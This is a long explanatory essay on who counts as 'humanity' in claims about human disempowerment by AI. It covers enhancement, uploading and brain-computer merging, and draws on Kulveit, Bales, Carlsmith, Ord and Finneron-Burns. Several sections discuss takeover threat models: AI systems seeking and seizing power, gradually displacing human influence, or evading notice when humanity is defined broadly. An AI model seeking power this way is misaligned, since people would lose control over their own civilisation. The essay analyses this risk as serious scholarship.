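# Whether enhanced, uploaded or AI-merged humans count as empowered humanity

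## What does it mean for humanity to be disempowered, and why does it matter who is human?

In writing about AI risk, human disempowerment means that people lose their influence over their own lives and the course of their civilisation. Some writers expect this to happen suddenly, through AI systems that seize power. Others describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps. In either case, people might go on living, even comfortably, while something else decides what happens to the world.

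Whether humanity has kept or lost power depends partly on who counts as human. This has seldom been a problem, because every candidate for power so far has been an ordinary person or an organisation of ordinary people. That could change. Drugs, genes or implants might raise some people's mental abilities far above the usual range. Brain devices might connect people to AI systems. A computer might one day run a particular person's mind. If such beings held power, one observer could say that humans had stayed in control, while another could say that humans had lost control and the word "human" had changed its meaning. Understanding this disagreement first requires knowing what disempowerment is, and writers on AI risk use the term in several ways.

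### Why people might stop mattering

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the gradual version in six steps. It begins with the fact that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. The paper calls a system "aligned" to the degree that the system does this, without claiming that it is just or never fails.

Kulveit and colleagues name two things that keep societal systems aligned with human interests. First, people steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human labour and thought, so they function less well if they neglect the people who supply them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

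Their example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can count on buying one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly working for their own gain, maintain a long supply chain. The buyer can pay for it because they also earn money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy depends on people as both workers and customers. Now suppose that AI does the work better and more cheaply at every stage. People lose their wages, human customers have less to spend, and firms have less reason to produce what those customers want. This illustrates the third step, that people have less influence over a system when it depends on them less.

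States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less cooperation from their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need even less. Culture has also been limited by its dependence on people, because ideas tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human hosts.

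The fourth and fifth steps make the drift worse. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems in one system also spread to others. For example, if a government hands out AI-made wealth to citizens who no longer earn, it eases their poverty but creates a new weakness, because they now depend on a state that hardly needs them.

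At the sixth step, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even food and land.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this story runs only towards more loss. He argues that people who saw their position slipping would organise and fight, and that trends would bend or reverse. This is a good point about forecasting, but a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether states, markets and culture might check one another, and argue that such checks often just move the weakness elsewhere. The objection also concerns only how likely disempowerment is, and leaves open what would count as disempowerment and whose disempowerment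 is at issue.

### Three senses, and only one about the species

The philosopher Adam Bales examines what disempowerment means in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but his distinctions also apply to slower processes. He starts by distinguishing power over a person, which is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do, from power to do things, which is the capacity to act.

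Bales distinguishes three senses of disempowerment. The first, **domination**, is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who sets the training regime with the team's consent, and for the players' good, has power over them but does not disempower them. The second, **incapacitation**, is losing the power to do things, especially the power to build a good life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. The third, **disenfranchisement**, is humanity as a species losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

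Domination and incapacitation happen to individuals, so they could affect a billion people and spare the rest. Disenfranchisement applies to humanity as a whole. Bales writes that it would rule out influence through democratic consultation, through "the dictatorial whims of a single human", or through any other process in which humans play a central role. So humanity would not be disenfranchised under a single human tyrant, because a human would still be deciding, even if billions of people had no say in anything and the tyrant dominated and incapacitated many of them.

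Bales lists a small group of humans seizing power with the help of AI as a separate form of disempowerment, but sets it aside to study takeover by AI.

Bales also treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree. In one of his cases, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He calls humanity largely disenfranchised there, though he grants that some would refuse to call it disempowered. In another, humans and AI systems live intermingled in one society, and the AI systems exert most of the control. He adds that this arrangement might even be just if the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans. Neither case includes anyone who is both human and AI.

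Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets the threshold differently. He argues from six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outdo the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that only look safe enough to deploy.
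4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause great damage.
5. This scales up until it permanently disempowers "~all of humanity".
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which is to say that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the chance of the whole scenario at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. He also worries specifically about unintentional disempowerment, and that condition matters once people start changing themselves by choice.

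The tilde in Carlsmith's fifth premise means "nearly", so a handful of people could keep their power without making the premise false. Bales's disenfranchisement, in its complete form, requires that no human play a central role, so a single human ruler would refute it. Changing who counts as human therefore affects the two claims differently. Bales's claim can depend on whether one powerful being counts, while Carlsmith's depends on how many beings count altogether, because "nearly all" is a proportion of the total.

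### Whom the writers count

These writers mostly do not say who counts as human. Kulveit and colleagues never do, though they come close twice. Their research priorities include how to tell "beneficial AI augmentation of human capabilities" from a harmful displacement of human influence, a question they leave open. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2016 described an economy of uploaded humans that runs too fast for anyone else to compete in. They do not say whether humanity would be disempowered in that economy or some humans would have outcompeted others.

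Bales gives no definition either. Carlsmith gives a partial one in a footnote, where he counts nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations as "human" because human agents make up their central part. This settles whether groups count as human, but does not help decide whether an altered individual does.

In another footnote, Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Toby Ord uses "humanity" much more broadly when defining existential catastrophe, to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. That definition may suit a discussion of what is worth preserving in the long run, but it would cause a problem in Carlsmith's fifth premise. An AI system that took over might itself be a moral agent. It would then count as part of humanity, and humanity could hardly lose power to it.

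The gap is clearest in the most recent of these works, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis of how AI could cause a disaster and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, which specifies who counts as human. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic means of regaining it, but they do not specify who counts as humanity. They also propose a notional scale for human agency, from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that it does not show how influence is distributed among people.

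Sienicki and Sienicki notice the difficulty in the case of extinction. They write that anyone who wanted to let humanity's successors carry on its prospects "would need to define continuity" and then revise the classification, but they do not attempt this themselves. Suppose every living person chose to become an upload, and the uploads governed themselves well. Humanity would be extinct by the biological definition, but nobody could tell from the definitions given whether it would also be disempowered.

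In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The holder of control may be biological, social, a combination of computer and physical machinery, or a mixture of these. They argue that control is always relative to somebody, and that one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. If they are right, the claim that "humanity has lost control" is incomplete until the speaker specifies which beings make up humanity.

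### Enhancement, merging and uploading

The question of who is human is pressing because people may not stay as they are. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, think AI will probably transform the brain as well as the world around it. They use the historian Michael Bess's term "Jetsons Fallacy" for the assumption that people will stay the same, after the cartoon family who live among clever machines but have brains just like their viewers'.

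**Cognitive enhancement** uses drugs, genetic changes or devices to raise mental ability beyond the usual human range in a living human body. In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, Walker (2008) predicted attempts within this century to make people smarter through genetic technology, nanotechnology or computer implants. For example, gene therapy could let a judge hold an entire legal code in memory. She would still have the same body and family, and no AI would do any of her thinking.

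A **merged human** is a living person whose thinking or acting runs partly through an AI system closely coupled to the brain. For example, a trader might decide to sell, while an AI system linked to her brain picks the price and the moment and places the order. This would require a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A person whose device only relays signals is not a merged human, because no AI does any of the thinking or acting. Elon Musk has spoken of "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence" as a way for people to avoid becoming obsolete. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) described an early aim of his company Neuralink, which was to link the brain directly to computers with an injectable mesh.

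An **upload**, or whole brain emulation, is a mind that runs on a computer by emulating the processes of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one of a human being. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* uses an example from the television series *Upload*, in which Nathan Brown has an accident in 2033, uploads his brain onto a computer and wakes up in a "digital heaven". *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* also describes a slower method, gradually replacing the nervous system with artificial parts. Part of the appeal of both is a longer life, since brains decay within decades and a mind on a computer could have a backup.

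### Two ways to make the claim false

Each of these changes could defeat a claim of disempowerment by keeping people powerful. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become a better or cheaper substitute for human minds across nearly all work. Enhancement would make people more capable, and if enhanced engineers, officials and soldiers remained worth employing, firms and states would still need humans. A person merged with an AI would bring its abilities to work as part of her own. Uploads could go further, because they might share the advantages that Kulveit and colleagues ascribe to AI labour, which does not tire and can be copied given enough computing power.

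Success of this kind might not extend to most people. An economy that needed only ten thousand enhanced specialists would need everyone else no more than an economy run by AI would. In Bales's terms, humanity would have escaped disenfranchisement, but most people could still suffer incapacitation.

Merging raises a further doubt about whether the human part of the pair does anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts away from the values that people working alone would have expressed, human influence shrinks even though humans are present throughout. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives an everyday example. An assistant first handles somebody's schedule, then drafts their emails, then suggests their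 goals, until the person merely approves plans that the AI initiates. Linking the AI more closely to the person's brain would not by itself prevent this.

The other way to defeat the claim that humanity is completely disenfranchised is to change who counts as human, which doesn't require anyone to gain or lose power. In a society where uploads hold every important office and unmodified humans (those who are not enhanced, merged or uploaded) live in comfort but have no say, humanity rules if uploads are human and is completely disenfranchised if they are not, even though the votes, budgets and orders are the same either way. Since one human ruler is enough to defeat a claim of complete disenfranchisement, a single upload in charge would also be enough, provided that uploads count. With merged humans, the claim can be defeated by treating the person and the AI as one human being, so that whatever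 the pair decides is a human decision. Counting enhanced people as human is such a small step that most readers would not notice taking it, at least for the judge with the good memory.

Changing who counts as human can also make a claim of disempowerment true. If only unmodified humans count, then humans would have no influence in a world where everyone had gladly modified themselves and ran their own affairs. That seems perverse. But a broader definition can harm unmodified people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that extending the category of "person" to non-human entities could dilute the standing of natural humans. If unmodified people lost all their influence to uploads, they might protest that humanity was no longer in control, and the uploads could reply, correctly under the broader definition, that humanity had never been so powerful.

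## Which definitions of humanity would include them?

The uploads in that exchange would need a definition of humanity to rely on. Writers on extinction and the far future disagree about who belongs to humanity, and their answers fall into four kinds.

Under the **species criterion**, humanity is the living members of *Homo sapiens*. This is probably what most people have in mind. *Human extinction*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, uses this criterion to define extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki's definition relies on it too. The enhanced judge and the merged trader would both count because each has a living human body, but an upload would not.

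Under the **descent criterion**, humanity includes anyone who was born of humans or was once human, whatever their present form. This includes uploads if an upload is the same person whose brain it emulates, which philosophers dispute. Few writers rely on descent alone. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, so this definition requires more than human ancestry.

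The **capacity criterion** is the view that humanity includes any being with the relevant abilities, such as moral agency, regardless of its body or ancestry. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies finds some support for this in the name *Homo sapiens*, which Linnaeus based on the character of the human mind rather than the shape of the body. It then raises the question of whether such a mind might do better in something other than the body of an upright ape.

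The **value criterion** is the view that what matters is whether those in control hold, or answer to, human values. It is more a proposal to stop worrying about who counts as human than a definition of humanity. Carlsmith does not adopt it, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes people who might find it attractive because they expect all highly intelligent minds to arrive at the same goals, and so see less to fear in AI systems taking charge. Carlsmith thinks people are mistaken if they expect this because they believe some goals are simply right. He points out that if engineers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to discover that it ought to win. Whether enhanced, uploaded or AI-merged people would keep human values is a separate and harder question.

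### The wide definitions of Bostrom and Ord

The two best-known wide definitions come from writers on existential risk. In a 2013 article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". His reason, which Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what it would mean for humanity to go extinct, is that the biological idea of a species may not match what people have reason to value. Bostrom wrote that if people changed themselves so much that they could no longer have children with today's humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

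His definition requires only intelligence and an origin on Earth. It doesn't require a human parent or a human past, so an AI system built on Earth would qualify. An intelligent octopus species that evolved after humans died out would also qualify, though hardly anyone would count that as humanity surviving.

Ord's definition of humanity includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and arguments. His test is stricter than Bostrom's, because a very intelligent system could still be unable to respond to moral reasons.

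Both men were writing about the long-term future, and it would be strange to call that future a catastrophe just because the people thriving in it had unfamiliar genes or none.

### Finneron-Burns's four cases

Finneron-Burns thinks the wide definitions leave out something important, but that the species criterion is too simple. She uses four imagined futures to make her argument.

In **Last Man Standing**, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, but Finneron-Burns doubts that anyone who worries about existential risk would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. She concludes that humanity is over, but admits that this is vague because it is unclear how many people would be enough to make up humanity.

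In **the Stupid Virus**, a disease removes everyone's ability to reason. In another version, people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. Either way, the survivors are still *Homo sapiens*, but they no longer make art or scientific discoveries or use complex language. Finneron-Burns says humanity has ended here too. Most people think human extinction would be worse than the extinction of another animal. She believes this is because of the abilities that would be lost, and in both versions people have already lost them.

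In **Hell on Earth**, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not think humanity had survived.

This is the least convincing of the four. Most people would surely say that humanity was suffering terribly, which it could only do if it still existed. Finneron-Burns's definition makes flourishing part of what humanity is, but flourishing might only be what makes humanity worth preserving. She raises this possibility herself when she discusses the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that there is reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state. Her definition also creates a problem for claims about power. If an AI government made everyone wretched, it would be natural to say that humanity had lost control of its future, but on her definition humanity would no longer exist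 and so could not be described as lacking control.

The cases so far suggest that a population of living human bodies is not enough. The fourth case tests whether bodies are needed. In it, everyone's mind runs on a machine. The uploads keep their memories and skills, go on making discoveries, and feel emotions. They may live longer than people do, without physical pain and with more free time. If humanity consists of reason, culture and flourishing, it survives intact in this case.

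Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than humans, people should engineer their own extinction to free up resources for them. Finneron-Burns replies that writers who reason this way do not seem to care about humans at all, only about what humans can do. She defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so humanity ends in all four cases. On her account, a future full of intelligent life but without humans is no better than human extinction.

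Her definition applies to humanity as a whole, so it does not exclude babies or people with severe dementia. It is less clear whether it includes people who have changed only in part. Enhanced and merged people still have human bodies, so they seem to qualify. In a footnote, she considers *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species of *Homo*. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not regard this as the end of humanity, and takes this as a sign that people do not really care about the species itself. So a human body apparently need not belong to *Homo sapiens*, but she does not say how different it could be.

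### Can kinship justify the line?

If uploads could do everything that people with bodies do, anyone who excludes them has to explain why bodies matter. Finneron-Burns accepts this and takes her answer from the moral philosopher Bernard Williams. She argues that it might matter to humans that humans, rather than robots, do the science and write the music, even though it would make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, because humans feel kinship with their own kind.

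Williams developed this idea in "The Human Prejudice", a reply to philosophers who regard favouring humans as a prejudice similar to racism or sexism. In his own summary, given in the University of Oregon's lecture notice *The Human Prejudice*, he says his critics are making "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs the argument in more detail.

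Bernard Williams's "The Human Prejudice" starts from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view. Things are important only to someone, and humans can matter more to other humans without being superior to anything. Critics want a better reason for favoring someone than "she's human", and usually propose a property such as rationality, sentience or moral agency. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because people care about them, then being human counts for the same reason. If the critic says that the world is better for containing rational beings, he is assuming the cosmic point of view that Williams rejects.

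Williams then imagines aliens arriving who are wiser and morally better than humans, and who conclude that the universe would be better without human prejudices, or without humans. He thinks one question would remain, "Which side are you on?", as Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts. Williams compares loyalty to the species with loyalty to a culture or an ethnic group. He knows that such loyalties have produced much violence and lying, but he does not think that this discredits them all.

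Critics also challenge that comparison. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that some group loyalties are admirable and others shameful, so it is fair to ask what justifies loyalty to humans. The notes also question whether valuing culture is just a human prejudice, since people could apply the same standard to an animal that had culture.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who argues that people have duties to radically enhanced and posthuman beings, objects that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects that this would not bother people much. Grau replies that Williams was using the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, rather than the biologist's concept.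 The silicon people, he says, would fit that everyday idea.

This is a good defence of Williams, but it makes his argument less useful to Finneron-Burns. If someone made of silicon can be one of us, running on silicon cannot rule out an upload. The remaining difference is that the silicon neighbours have faces and bodies and have always lived among other people. An upload who rings her daughter every Sunday has lost her body but kept much of the shared life. Her daughter might feel as close to her as ever, while a stranger might feel nothing for her.

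Kinship also works better in the alien case because everybody knows who the aliens are. Uploads would come from existing families, and people would disagree about whether they had ever left. Loyalty to one's own kind doesn't settle who belongs to it. Uploads would have loyalties too, and would presumably count themselves as part of the group.

Kinship can therefore support part of Finneron-Burns's position. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, writes that advocates of genetic enhancement tend to dismiss species membership as morally irrelevant, and Williams gives their opponents an answer. People who want embodied humans to keep running the world do not have to prove that bodies are superior, but they would still need a separate argument that uploads are outsiders.

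### Three kinds of extinction

People who say they want to prevent human extinction can have the same disagreement without it showing. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three meanings of the term. **Terminal extinction** happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. **Final extinction** happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors. **Normative extinction** happens if there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

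In one of Torres's scenarios, genetic engineering produces posthumans who connect their brains to the internet and do not age, and the last members of *Homo sapiens* then die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the posthumans are successors. It is also normative extinction if the posthumans lack something that the person judging thinks successors should have. Replacement by uploads would be judged the same way. It would be only terminal extinction if the uploads were conscious and had whatever else mattered, but people who consider consciousness essential would also call it normative extinction if the uploads behaved like people and felt nothing.

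In another of the futures, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Torres counts anything that comes after humanity as a successor, so even this future avoids final extinction, though it is terminal and normative extinction. "Successor" is a much looser idea here than descent, since the paperclip maker was never human and has no human parents.

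Posthumans might also keep unmodified people in pens, like sheep, or in their homes as pets. This would not be any of the three kinds of extinction, but the people kept this way would have lost all their influence. Somebody who asked only about extinction would miss that loss.

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres argues that two people who both say they oppose human extinction can want opposite things, because one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* while the other would be content to see a successor replace it. This is right, and it also applies to people who agree that humans must stay in control.

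Torres overstates how many people hold the more extreme view, describing leading transhumanists (who want to transform humanity) and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) as largely indifferent to the fate of *Homo sapiens* once posthumans arrive. Shiller's argument does support replacing the species, and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote cheerfully that the human race was in its last century. But Bostrom's remark that a transformation need not be a catastrophe does not imply that people who decline it can be discarded.

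### One distribution of power, several answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Suppose that somebody could measure influence over the world's important decisions, with power understood, as Bales understands it, as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money is one example. Nobody can really measure influence this precisely, but suppose that the shares in some future year were these:

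| Group | Share of influence | Species criterion | Descent criterion | Capacity criterion that admits AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified humans | 5% | counts | counts | counts |
| Enhanced humans | 10% | counts | counts | counts |
| Merged humans | 25% | counts | counts | counts |
| Uploads | 35% | does not count | counts | counts |
| AI systems | 25% | does not count | does not count | counts |
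| **Humanity's share** | | **40%** | **75%** | **100%** |

Humans have become a minority in their own civilisation if humanity is defined by species. They hold a comfortable majority if it is defined by descent, and all the power if it is defined by capacity.

The value criterion has no column because its result depends on which groups hold or answer to human values, as well as on their shares. The figure would be 5% if only the unmodified humans did, 65% if every group except the uploads did, and 100% if every group did.

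Some of the table's entries are also open to dispute. The table credits merged humans with all of their 25%, although an AI does part of their thinking or acting. If only half of that influence belonged to the human side, the species total would fall from 40% to 27.5%. The descent total excludes AI systems because the criterion requires a being to have been born of humans or to have once been human. Moravec called thinking machines humanity's "artificial progeny", and if building something counted as parenthood, the descent total would also be 100%.

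Unmodified humans hold 5% in every column, so one of them might feel no better on learning that humanity controlled 75% of the world.

### Why the widest definition would miss an AI takeover

Now suppose that over the following decade the AI systems' share rises from 25% to 95%, while uploads keep 2% and unmodified, enhanced and merged humans keep 1% each. Humanity's share falls from 40% to 3% on the species criterion and from 75% to 5% on the descent criterion. On the capacity criterion it stays at 100%, so anyone monitoring that figure for a loss of human control would see no sign of one.

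Ord's definition would cause this problem for Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment, as one of Carlsmith's comparisons helps to show. He likens disempowered humans to chimpanzees, which have no say in a world run by many competing people. Biologists classify humans as apes, so it is true that apes run the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in it.

A defender of Ord could answer that his definition admits only moral agents. A machine that could not respond to moral reasons would not belong to humanity, so its takeover would count as a loss. This is an advantage over Bostrom's definition, which requires only intelligence. Under that definition, a superintelligent AI that killed everyone would itself count as "humanity". Torres points out that humanity would then not be extinct, if extinction means that it existed at one time and does not exist later. Torres says the killing would be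 more like genocide than the murder of everyone.

But this answer is limited, because a moral agent is a being that can respond to moral reasons, even if it doesn't always do so. Human dictators are moral agents, and an AI system that understood every argument against seizing power but seized it anyway could be one too.

A better answer is that Ord was defining catastrophe. If an AI takeover led to a worthless future, his definition would classify it as a catastrophe regardless of who held power, because it would destroy humanity's potential. The definition therefore works for his purpose, but this does not mean that people can use it to find out who is in control.

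Carlsmith needs a narrower group for another reason. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but he wants it to be "a path we chose, on purpose". That condition only makes sense if "we" excludes the AI systems. If they already counted as part of humanity, a decision they made alone could count as humanity's choice to share power with them.

As with the capacity criterion, humanity's share under any other criterion stays the same when power moves between groups that the criterion counts together. If uploads took the whole 40% held by unmodified, enhanced and merged humans in the first distribution, humanity's share under the descent criterion would stay at 75%, even though nobody with a living human body would have any influence left. Under the species criterion, merged humans could take all of unmodified humans' power without changing the total.

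### The danger of a narrow definition

Defining humanity narrowly also has risks, because people have used narrow definitions of "human" to do great harm. Defenders of slavery and colonial rule justified denying rights to the people they oppressed by describing them as less than fully human. A narrow definition might harm uploads in a similar way. An upload who was a citizen last week and remembers voting would have good reason to object if a definition took away her vote.

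One reply is that the species criterion was not to blame for the older exclusions, because it would have included everyone whom slaveholders treated as less than human. Racists have more often appealed to capacities, and Grau cites supposed differences in intelligence as an example of their excuses. Tests of capacity can still exclude people today. Williams noted that infants and people with Alzheimer's disease may lack the properties that philosophers use to define a person. The species criterion requires no such test. A supporter of the capacity criterion can avoid the problem by counting all members of *Homo sapiens* and adding other beings with the right abilities, as Greaves and MacAskill do with descendants.

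One can also separate belonging to humanity from having rights. Grau defends the moral importance of being human but allows that a non-human could have equal or higher moral status. Someone could therefore say that uploads are not human but deserve everything a human deserves, including a vote. On this view, their 35% should still have its own row in the table, which would record who holds power without settling who ought to hold it.

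This position is reasonable but would be hard to maintain in practice, because people speak of *human* rights, and many would conclude that a being outside humanity had none. Williams's defence of favouring humans is also weaker here than it is for animals. According to Grau, Williams thought people might rarely have tried to justify the preference partly because no non-humans could demand a justification. He also observed that oppressed people come of age when they speak for themselves, which other animals will never do. Uploads could speak for themselves from their first day, and some of their listeners would have known them before they were uploaded.

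## Does a cognitively enhanced person stop being human at some point?

Cognitive enhancement seems less likely than merging with AI or uploading to make someone stop being human, because an enhanced person keeps a living human body. A judge enhanced to hold a legal code in her head is plainly still human. But after a hundred enhancements, she might have little in common with anyone who stopped at the first.

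### What enhancement can do in 2026

Nobody is close to a hundredth improvement. Stimulant drugs are the best-tested method, and their effects are small. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined the results of trials in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about a tenth, while amphetamine had no clear overall effect. A fifth of a standard deviation would be 3 points on an IQ scale, though the trials measured things like recall and attention rather than IQ. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers the harder task of choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, people tried harder but chose their moves less well.

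Embryo selection is newer. Fertility doctors often create several embryos for a couple, and a company can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny estimated effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score. Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that ranking embryos by score works best with at least five, because embryos from the same parents are so alike.

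Scores also tend to predict less well within families, because they partly reflect family circumstances that siblings share. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings.

Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If a genetic score captures a share *r* of the variance in IQ, its predictions for one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(*r*/2) points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in IQ from choosing it is about 1.54 × 15 × √(*r*/2) points.

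*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, uses a large study of siblings to set 14% as the upper limit on what a score of this kind could capture, which gives a gain of about 6 points. The essay points out that when a person takes a test twice within a month, the results differ by 8 points on average. It puts the accuracy of scores available in 2022 at 4.9%, which would give under 4 points. More embryos don't help much. For educational attainment, choosing from ten embryos instead of one gains about ten months of schooling, but gaining another ten months would take a thousand embryos.

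Companies advertise larger numbers. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus predicts an average difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. This is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos, and by the company's own method, the top embryo's advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points. Nucleus says its model explains about 19% of the variation, and putting that figure into the formula gives almost exactly the same result. The company and the essay therefore disagree mainly about how accurate a score can be, and much less about the gain a given accuracy would produce.

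Nucleus tested its model on adult siblings of European ancestry, and nobody has measured the intelligence of children chosen this way. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the model's accuracy, including for IQ, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

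Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person could pass on to their children. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. No edit has yet produced a measured gain in human intelligence. An editor would not know which changes to make because, as Porneso explains, almost all the variants in polygenic scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

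Little of this counts as enhancement under a strict definition, because it takes hardly anyone beyond the usual human range. Erler and Müller (2023), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, also note that philosophers often distinguish enhancements from tools such as calculators, which produce an answer without improving the user's arithmetic. Embryo selection changes which child is born rather than improving any particular person, and the parents could have had the same child by luck.

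### The argument from small steps

Radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond anything humans can now do, is therefore hypothetical. But it might arrive through many small gains, and this suggests an argument that it could never end anyone's humanity:

1. An ordinary person is human.
2. If a person is human, then someone slightly more able, but otherwise the same, is human too.
3. So a person is still human after any number of slight gains.

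Suppose each gain is worth 6 IQ points. After a hundred gains, the IQ scale would no longer mean anything, and the person might read a library in an afternoon and conduct forty negotiations at once. The argument implies that she is still as human as anyone else.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. From these plausible steps, the absurd conclusion seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap.

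The argument about enhancement also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that the woman with the library is not human could argue that removing one slight gain would not make her human, and neither would removing the next. After a hundred removals, they would have to conclude that an ordinary person is not human. Since the same reasoning supports opposite conclusions, it cannot establish by itself whether she is human.

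Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, so one particular grain does make the heap. Others think that truth comes in degrees. If each gain made "she is human" a thousandth less true, nobody would notice a single gain, but after five hundred the claim would be only half true. A third group holds that there are many acceptable places to draw the line. One of the gains always crosses it, but which one depends on where the line is drawn.

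On all of these accounts, two things can be very different even if nobody can say where one becomes the other. A baby is not an adult, though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one. Governments still need a voting age, so they choose a birthday, and a law about enhanced people could set a limit in the same way. The limit would be partly arbitrary, which is a reason not to let too much depend on it.

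Whether there is any puzzle here also depends on what "human" means. Under the descent criterion, the second premise is true, because getting cleverer cannot change the fact that somebody was born of humans. It is also true under the capacity criterion, which sets a minimum, because each gain takes a person further above it. The argument becomes a real sorites only if a person can stop being human by becoming too able. Nicholas Agar and Francis Fukuyama both give reasons to think something important could be lost that way.

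### Agar on what radical enhancement would cost

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences and ways of living that are valuable to members of one species might not be valuable to members of another. He thinks radically enhanced people might lose their connection to things that give human lives much of their value, even if their new lives seemed excellent to them.

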